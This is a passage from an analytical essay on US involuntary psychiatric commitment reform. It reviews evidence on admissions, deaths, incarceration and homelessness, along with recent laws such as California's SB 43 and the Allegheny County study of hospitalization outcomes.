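The longer stays are also hard to interpret. Faulkner and colleagues suggest that the less ill involuntary patients became voluntary, which left a sicker involuntary group. This could raise the average stay in both groups without anyone staying longer. Suppose two voluntary patients each stay 10 days, and two involuntary patients stay 20 and 40 days. The averages are 10 and 30 days. If the 20-day patient signs in voluntarily instead, the averages rise to 13.3 and 40 days.

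This cannot be the whole explanation in Arkansas. For the two groups combined, the average stay rose from about 30 days in 1977–78 to 35 days in 1979–80. Total days in the hospital rose about 10 percent, even though admissions fell slightly. Staff had feared that the law would force them to discharge people too early, but there is no sign in these figures that it did.

Involuntary admissions also began to rise again. They had fallen from 356 in the summer of 1977 to 112 in the spring of 1979, but rose to 192 a year later. Much of the increase came from new procedures that let judges or police send someone straight to the state hospital for evaluation. By then, judges' detention orders accounted for 19 percent of all admissions.

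Arkansas had small state hospitals for short stays and fairly good community services, so a similar law might have had more effect in a state with large, crowded hospitals. Admissions had also been falling for years before 1978, which makes the small overall decline even weaker evidence that the law kept people out of hospitals.

### More admissions and less time

The 1981 article *Legislating social control of the mentally ill in California* reports that the rate of involuntary admissions to state hospitals had risen since the LPS Act, while voluntary admissions had fallen sharply. Hart had thought that fewer people were being committed in the state. The article attributes many of the continuing involuntary admissions at state and local hospitals to gaps between the law and its implementation. It also suggests that professionals, courts and families still wanted a way to control mentally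 ill people.

More admissions don't necessarily mean more confinement. Suppose a court commits a man under the old law and he spends a year in the hospital. That counts as one involuntary admission. Under the LPS Act, the police bring him in four times in a year, and the hospital holds him for 17 days each time. That counts as four admissions, but he spends only 68 days in the hospital, more than 80 percent less time than before. Researchers would need to count individual patients to know whether the Act confined fewer people, and days to know whether it confined people for less time.

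This also helps explain why people who worked with the Act complained that it kept patients out. At the California Legislature's hearing in 1984, Short said it was often extremely difficult to get people who belonged in state hospitals admitted, and that those who got in stayed too briefly for staff to identify their problems or help them apply for benefits. A much smaller hospital system can admit many people for short stays and still turn others away.

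In 1979 Washington broadened its definition of grave disability, which let researchers study a change in the other direction. Mary Durham and John La Fond wrote about the consequences in 1985. Durham and Pierce (1986) used records from the state hospitals and from the commitment authorities in the two largest counties. Involuntary hospitalizations rose immediately before the change as well as after it, and voluntary patients virtually disappeared from the state hospitals. More of the commitments rested on *parens patriae* grounds, as the new law's wording would suggest.

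The new wording can't account for the whole increase, because part of it came before the law changed. Officials may have begun applying the broader test early, or the public pressure that led the legislature to widen the law may also have led doctors and judges to commit more people.

Voluntary patients became less common in hospitals in both California, which narrowed its commitment law, and Washington, which widened its own, so the commitment test is unlikely to be the main reason. A hospital with few beds may give them to patients a court has ordered it to admit, leaving less room for people who seek admission themselves. Counties in California were also taking over more of the care that voluntary patients used. If a shortage of beds caused the decline in Washington, widening the law may have made it harder for people to get hospital treatment voluntarily.

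### Did judges and doctors bend the rules?

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum offered the best-known explanation for this mixed record in his 1994 book *Almost a Revolution*. He thought judges and doctors resisted rules that seemed to ignore patients' need for treatment, and applied them loosely to commit people they believed needed it. He extended this explanation to other countries in a 1997 article, also called *Almost a revolution*, arguing that when a law does not reflect widely held moral sentiments, people apply it in ways that bring it closer to those sentiments.

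He has good evidence for this. In the Los Angeles hearings, refusal of medication was accepted in place of evidence that a person could not obtain food or shelter. North Carolina judges committed people while admitting that they had heard no evidence of danger. Commitments in Washington State began to rise before the legislature changed the law.

There is also evidence that officials took the criteria seriously. Steven Segal and colleagues concluded that staff in California psychiatric emergency rooms generally applied the legal criteria when deciding whom to hold. *Parens Patriae Considerations in the Commitment Process* reports that earlier studies found psychiatrists "appropriately attentive" to danger when deciding whether to seek a commitment. In North Carolina, the judges refused to commit more than half of the people who had not been shown to be dangerous, even though psychiatrists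 wanted to commit nearly all of them.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they come from different stages of commitment. Emergency staff often see a patient when his behavior is at its worst and the evidence of danger is clearest. By the time of a hearing he may be calm, and the people who want to keep him must argue from his history or his refusal of treatment. Emergency staff could therefore follow the law even if judges later stretched it.

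High commitment rates alone do not show who is not following the rules. In *Process analysis of judges' commitment decisions*, five Massachusetts judges rated 35 patients on 26 characteristics and committed nearly all of them. The study suggests that psychiatrists may have been too cautious, bringing only the strongest cases to court. But judges who simply approved every petition would have produced the same result. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know about patients for whom psychiatrists never filed petitions, and whether the judges would have released anyone with a weaker case.

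Appelbaum's thesis also needs limits to be testable. If commitments stay high after a reform, he can say that officials resisted the law, and if they fall, he can say that the law matched what people already believed. A more useful prediction from the thesis is that officials will bend the rules mainly for people who are very ill and could benefit from treatment, whether or not they are dangerous. Hiday's figures cannot test this, because she recorded how dangerous people seemed in court but not how much treatment would help them. The man who owned his house and listened to baseball in his bedroom doesn't fit the prediction well, because his judge seems to have deferred to a psychiatrist without any evidence that the man needed help.

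## Deaths, jails and homelessness: what the reform is blamed for

Critics of the reform worry more about cases in which officials followed the new commitment rules and someone died, went to jail or became homeless than about officials who bent the rules. Some of this harm may come from the narrower test for commitment, and some from closing hospital beds without replacing them. A state can do either without the other. Judges in a state that closes its wards but keeps the old test have nowhere to send the people they commit. A state can also narrow its test and still help anyone willing to accept it, if it pays for clinics and housing.

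### "Dying with their rights on"

The phrase "dying with their rights on" comes from the title of a 1974 article by Darold Treffert, the psychiatrist who ran the state mental health institute at Winnebago, Wisconsin. He described a 49-year-old woman with anorexia who had lost a great deal of weight and refused psychiatric help. Her family and her doctor asked a court to order psychiatric observation. The judge thought the danger was not immediate, so the woman went home, and three weeks later she starved to death.

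Treffert's other Wisconsin patient was a 19-year-old student who took a massive overdose and survived only because friends happened to visit. After two days in intensive care she moved to a psychiatric ward, where she denied any suicidal intent and insisted on leaving. Lawyers told her family she did not meet the new test. She left and hanged herself the next day.

The first death raises a strong objection to *Lessard*'s requirement of immediate harm. Starvation can kill as surely as a jump from a bridge, and Sprecher did not explain why a slower death should matter less. But Treffert wrote that the woman was in general contact with reality, so a court might have found that she could make her own decision. The student had made a recent attempt, as *Lessard* required, and a judge might have found that she was about to make another, but her family never asked one to decide. The lawyers may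 have been too cautious, but the new law still affected what happened, because families act on what lawyers tell them.

Treffert's best-known case predates the reform. In November 1971, in a Michigan university town, two young women stood on a street corner for hours, silently staring at each other. The police wanted to hold them for observation, but the city and prosecuting attorneys said that state law allowed this only for people who seemed obviously dangerous. About 30 hours later the women set themselves on fire in a suicide pact, and one died. When Psychiatric News interviewed Treffert in 2002, its article presented the case as a consequence of *Lessard*. The case does show how a danger test can fail, but it happened eleven months before *Lessard* was decided, and Michigan did not adopt its new mental health code until 1974.

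Reports like these cannot show how many deaths the new test caused, because Treffert chose the cases because of how they ended. Suppose that courts turn away 500 people in a year and five of them die within three months. The test caused one death if four of the five would have died even after a short commitment, and five deaths if none would have. To find out which, a researcher would need to know what happened to similar people whom the courts did commit. An editorial letter, also called *Dying With Their Rights On*, describes three people in Wisconsin who died soon after petitions to commit them failed, but more cases of this kind do not provide that comparison. Shore (1978), in *The Commitment Process for Psychiatric Patients*, concluded that new laws in the western states sometimes led to the neglect of severely psychotic people, which also leaves open how many deaths the laws caused.

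Treffert collected cases for psychiatrists to weigh and did not claim to have measured anything. He also acknowledged the opposite mistake, such as taking an immigrant's broken English for psychosis. A single case can still show a gap in a law, and Wisconsin spent decades trying to close this one. Its 1976 statute covered people whose judgment was dangerously impaired. In 1996 the legislature added a "fifth standard" for people with a history of major mental illness who need treatment to prevent further deterioration and cannot understand the treatment's advantages and disadvantages. The state must also show that without treatment they will suffer severe harm and lose the ability to function independently or to control their thoughts or actions.

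The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld this standard in 2002. The case concerned Dennis H., a man with schizophrenia who had stopped eating and drinking, which had once before put him in hospital with kidney failure. The justices reasoned that people who meet the standard are "clearly dangerous to themselves" because they cannot make decisions about treatment. Wisconsin thus kept dangerousness as its test but defined it to include much of what Stone had proposed as need for treatment.

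### From hospital to jail

In 1970, state and county mental hospitals held nearly 400,000 adults, and prisons and jails held about 360,000. By 2010, according to *Mental disorders and criminal legal involvement*, the hospitals held fewer than 50,000 and the prisons and jails more than 1.6 million. The hospital population fell by about 350,000, while the prison and jail population rose by about 1.24 million. Even if every lost hospital place had put one more person in prison or jail, that would explain only 28 percent of the increase.

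The charge is nearly as old as the LPS Act. In 1972 the California psychiatrist Marc Abramson published a paper on what he called the "criminalization" of mentally disordered behavior. *Failure to treat* reports his main finding, that the number of people found incompetent to stand trial in his county doubled in the year after the Act took effect.

The Act could plausibly have caused such a rise because it left the rules for criminal defendants unchanged. A hospital could usually hold a disturbed man for only 17 days under the Act, but if the police charged him with a minor offense and a judge found him unfit for trial, the state could hold him much longer. *Jackson v. Indiana* did not limit such confinement until June 1972. If officials were using criminal charges to hold people longer, the cause was the new commitment law rather than a shortage of beds, because incompetent defendants generally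 went to hospitals. Still, Abramson's figure covers one county and one year, and a doubling could mean ten more defendants or several hundred.

California's prisons provide weaker evidence. Capitol Weekly reports that in 1971 prison officials asked for an 84-bed psychiatric unit near Vacaville and 1,200 psychiatric beds near San Luis Obispo. The officials did not mention the emptying of the hospitals in their memos. The Act had taken effect only about 18 months earlier, and many of the inmates who needed these beds had probably been in prison since before then.

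Raphael and Stoll (2013), in *Assessing the Contribution of the Deinstitutionalization of the Mentally Ill to Growth*, give the best national estimate of how many people who would once have lived in mental hospitals were now behind bars. For 1950 to 1980, they found no shift from hospitals to prisons and jails in any demographic group. For 1980 to 2000, they found a shift among both men and women, largest among white men. The shift accounted for 4 to 7 percent of the growth in incarceration.

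The timing does not fit a simple claim that stricter commitment laws sent large numbers of people to prison. California, Massachusetts, Washington and Wisconsin all rewrote their laws before 1980, and the hospitals emptied fastest in the early 1970s, so some of that shift should appear in those years. The laws could have had a delayed effect, since a test adopted in 1976 still kept people out of hospital in 1990. But by then there were also far fewer beds, and the estimate cannot show which mattered more. It could also miss people who spend a few days in jail at a time, or defendants whom a judge sends to a hospital.

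The early effect was small partly because many of the people leaving the hospitals were old. At a hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, a subcommittee chairman released a count showing that state hospitals lost about 190,000 patients between 1969 and 1974. People over 65, who rarely go to prison, accounted for about 76,000 of that decline, or 40 percent. The count starts from a higher total than Mechanic and Rochefort's. Harcourt treats the emptying of the hospitals as a precedent for reducing the number of prisoners, and asks how the country could do better this time.

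Prison totals also leave out what happens in the lower criminal courts. Hochstedler (1986), in *Criminal Prosecution of the Mentally Disordered*, studied 379 cases from 1981 to 1983 in one county, apparently Milwaukee. A unit in the district attorney's office had identified every defendant as mentally disordered. In 85 percent of the cases, the alleged conduct was only a misdemeanor. In 61 percent, prosecutors or judges imposed mental health treatment, for example as a condition of pretrial release.

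These officials could require treatment without proving that the defendant was about to hurt anyone, which civil courts could no longer do after *Lessard*. That made criminal court an attractive substitute for commitment. But Hochstedler had no cases from before 1972 to compare, and she wrote that earlier research had not established how often officials used criminal law to require treatment. The 379 cases involved only 282 people over three years, although the study left out the city court, which handled many minor offenses. About a third of the cases involved someone already in treatment when arrested, so a lack of care cannot explain them all.

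Police encounters related to mental illness also rose, by 227 percent in a 1981 study by Bonovitz and Bonovitz cited in *Mental Health Risk Factors and Parole Decisions*. An encounter need not lead to an arrest, however, and under laws like California's, being taken in by the police is one of the main ways people enter a hospital.

Abramson's concern about defendants found incompetent to stand trial now looks more important than it did in 1972. They have overwhelmed state hospitals in most states, and many wait in jail for a bed. Civil liberties groups have sued states to get them into hospitals. In California, nearly all of the 5,800 patients in the five remaining state hospitals came through the criminal justice system. The shortage of beds now causes much of the harm, since courts have already ordered treatment for the defendants who are waiting.

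Figures on prisoners with a mental illness are also easy to misread. Between 2019 and August 2024, the share of California's prisoners with a diagnosed mental illness rose from 29.1 to 38.2 percent, but their number fell slightly, from about 36,000 to 35,000, because the prison population shrank from 124,000 to 92,000. The 2024 number is close to the number of patients in the state's mental hospitals at their peak in 1959, but California now has more than twice as many residents as it did then, and many of these prisoners would never have qualified for a state hospital.

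### A place to live

State hospitals gave patients a place to live, among other things. The LPS Act did not require anyone to provide other housing, and Morain regards the lack of housing as one of the act's most serious failures.

The hospitals had been losing patients for 25 years before homelessness became a national political issue in the early 1980s. If discharge alone had put people on the street, the crisis should have begun about ten years earlier. In 1974 Treffert cited a report from Suffolk County, New York, of 5,000 former patients on welfare with no family or job, but many such people could still rent a cheap room. Suppose a man receives $250 a month and rents a room for $150. If the rent rises to $400 and his benefits rise only to $350, he loses the room, even though neither the commitment law nor the number of hospital beds has changed.

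Comparing states suggests that housing also matters. Nearly all states narrowed their commitment laws and closed most of their psychiatric beds. According to Capitol Weekly, California has 180,000 homeless people, far more than any other state, and 47 percent of the country's chronically homeless people with disabilities. Only about an eighth of Americans live there. Since almost every state made the same changes, they cannot explain why California has so much more homelessness. High rents can explain some of the difference. People with severe mental illness are often among the first to lose their homes when rents rise, because they have little money and may be difficult tenants.

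California also failed to build the services that might have kept former patients housed. In February 1975 the state's Auditor General found that patients who left state hospitals often ended up in local hospitals because counties had too few other services. A day in a local hospital cost $125, compared with $39 in a state hospital. Neighborhoods also resisted group homes. Lanterman won laws in 1970 and 1971 that barred towns from using zoning to exclude these homes, but five years later he still called local zoning a major obstacle.

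Governor Jerry Brown promised another $82.6 million for local programs in 1978. That June, voters approved Proposition 13, which cut property taxes, and a bill by Lanterman to protect services from the cuts died in committee the next day. By October, according to Lanterman, less than $10 million of the promised money had arrived.

A different commitment test would not have filled this gap. A judge with broader powers could have sent more people to a hospital for a few weeks, but they would still have needed somewhere to live afterwards. The test matters most for people who refuse an offered room because they are too ill to see that they need it. Nobody can tell how many such people there are while there are too few rooms to offer.

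### The authors' doubts

The three men whose names are on the Act each came to criticize its results, but they did not blame the same thing.

Short was the first to complain. At a hearing in Stockton in August 1973, he said that hospitals were turning away patients they should admit and releasing others too soon, and he wanted the law changed to stop both. His complaint was about the commitment rules themselves. He also had a local reason to want fuller wards, because the future of Stockton's state hospital was in doubt.

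Lanterman blamed funding, and complained to President Carter's commission in 1977 that the money saved on hospitals had not been spent on caring for the patients who left them. In 1978 he told the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that his life's work was coming to "a rather sad and confused conclusion". He never turned against the commitment test. He defended the Act whenever people criticized it and amended it every year until he retired.

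Petris was the least certain. In an oral history recorded in 1989, he said he had wanted to protect patients by giving them rights, but had seen more of them become homeless or go to jail. He had been "tormented personally" and did not know whether the "horror stories" he heard were a few unavoidable failures, or whether reversing the reform would bring back the old abuses. His uncertainty was reasonable, because he could not tell from stories about some people outside the hospital what would have happened to them inside it.

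### When doctors disagree

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) found a way to make that comparison for one group of patients in *A Danger to Self and Others*, a study of involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. An emergency room doctor there can have someone held for up to five days if mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others. A longer stay needs a court's approval.

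The study compared patients who came to the same hospital during the same kind of shift but saw different doctors. Which doctor a patient sees is largely a matter of chance, because the next available doctor usually takes the next urgent case. Doctors near the lenient end hospitalized 64 percent of the people they evaluated, while those near the strict end hospitalized 93 percent. Comparing the people doctors held with those they released would be misleading, because doctors presumably hold the people who seem most at risk.

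Suppose a lenient doctor and a strict doctor each see 1,000 similar patients. The strict doctor hospitalizes 930 and the lenient one 640. If three more of the strict doctor's patients die in the next three months, the 290 extra hospitalizations are the likely cause, so each one raised the risk of death by about one percentage point.

The researchers applied this method to 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023. They estimated that 43 percent of the people evaluated were "judgment calls", whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release. The table shows their estimates for this group.

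| Outcome within three months | If released | If hospitalized |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Hospitalization nearly doubled both risks, even though patients on a locked ward have less opportunity to commit crimes, which should have lowered the first.

The researchers looked for reasons. Patients' earnings fell by about $1,100 in the quarter after the evaluation, or 19 percent of what employed patients had been earning. More people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year began to use one. Hospitalization did not noticeably increase outpatient care or the use of prescribed medication. Lost earnings probably do not explain everything, because the researchers still found more deaths, but no clear drop in earnings, among people whom a court did not keep past the first five days.

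These results apply only to people whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would not. Every doctor may well hospitalize a student who has just taken a massive overdose. Allegheny County also hospitalizes an unusually high share of the people its doctors evaluate, 78 percent in this study, perhaps partly because a man with mental illness shot nine people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. In a county that hospitalizes a smaller share, the people doctors disagree about would be sicker and might benefit from hospitalization.

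The study also assumes that the emergency room doctor affects a patient's later life only by deciding whether to hospitalize him, which no test can prove. It found no significant effect on criminal charges of all kinds, or on violent charges among people whom the police had brought in, though there were few such people. Replying to a critic of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Liberty Street Economics' shorter account of the study, the researchers wrote that their data did not include exact release dates, so they could not measure how the length of a stay changed its effects. They also describe the findings as preliminary.

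Everyone in the study came under Pennsylvania's danger law, so it does not compare a danger test with a need-for-treatment test. It weakens an assumption behind many complaints about the reform, that when a doctor is unsure whether to hospitalize someone, hospitalizing them can do no harm. It also gives little support to a version of the old system with longer stays, because it measured short stays with weak follow-up. A hospital that kept people until they were well and then found them housing might produce different results.

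### Widening the test again

Lawmakers are making commitment easier. Emanuel and colleagues list California, New York, Maryland, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington, D.C., among the places that have broadened their commitment powers or are considering doing so.

California's SB 43, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, adds personal safety and necessary medical care to food, clothing and shelter in the test for grave disability. It also covers severe addiction to drugs or alcohol, even if the person has no other mental disorder. Treffert's starving patient would fit this definition more easily than the old one, and so would a diabetic man who refuses insulin because he believes it is poison.

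SB 43 also makes grave disability easier to prove. In conservatorship cases, an expert witness can now rely on what other health professionals wrote in the patient's medical record, which the hearsay rules had restricted. The statute does not create beds, but in March 2024 voters approved Proposition 1, which directs billions of dollars to housing for chronically homeless people with mental illness. Darrell Steinberg, then the mayor of Sacramento, wanted to give people with mental illness a legal right to care, like the one California gave people with developmental disabilities in 1969. Opponents have objected to the cost and the difficulty of deciding who would qualify.

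President Trump's executive order of July 24, 2025, "Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets", encourages the commitment of people with mental illness who are dangerous, or who live on the street and cannot care for themselves. It directs the attorney general to seek the reversal of court decisions that impede such commitments and to help states adopt broader standards. It also directs federal agencies to end support for "housing first" programs, which offer homeless people a home without requiring treatment.

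The order cannot change a state's commitment law, and *O'Connor* still protects a harmless person who can live safely outside a hospital. It also does not repeal the general ban on Medicaid payments for adults under 65 in mental institutions, which gave states a reason to close beds. Commitment may also be a poor way to reach homeless people. In Allegheny County, only 3 percent of the people whom doctors evaluated had used a shelter in the year before, although that figure does not count people who slept outside.

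California let counties postpone SB 43 until January 1, 2026, and most did. Every county must now use the wider definition. To obtain a conservatorship, a county must still meet the standard of proof set in *Roulet* and then find the person somewhere to live.
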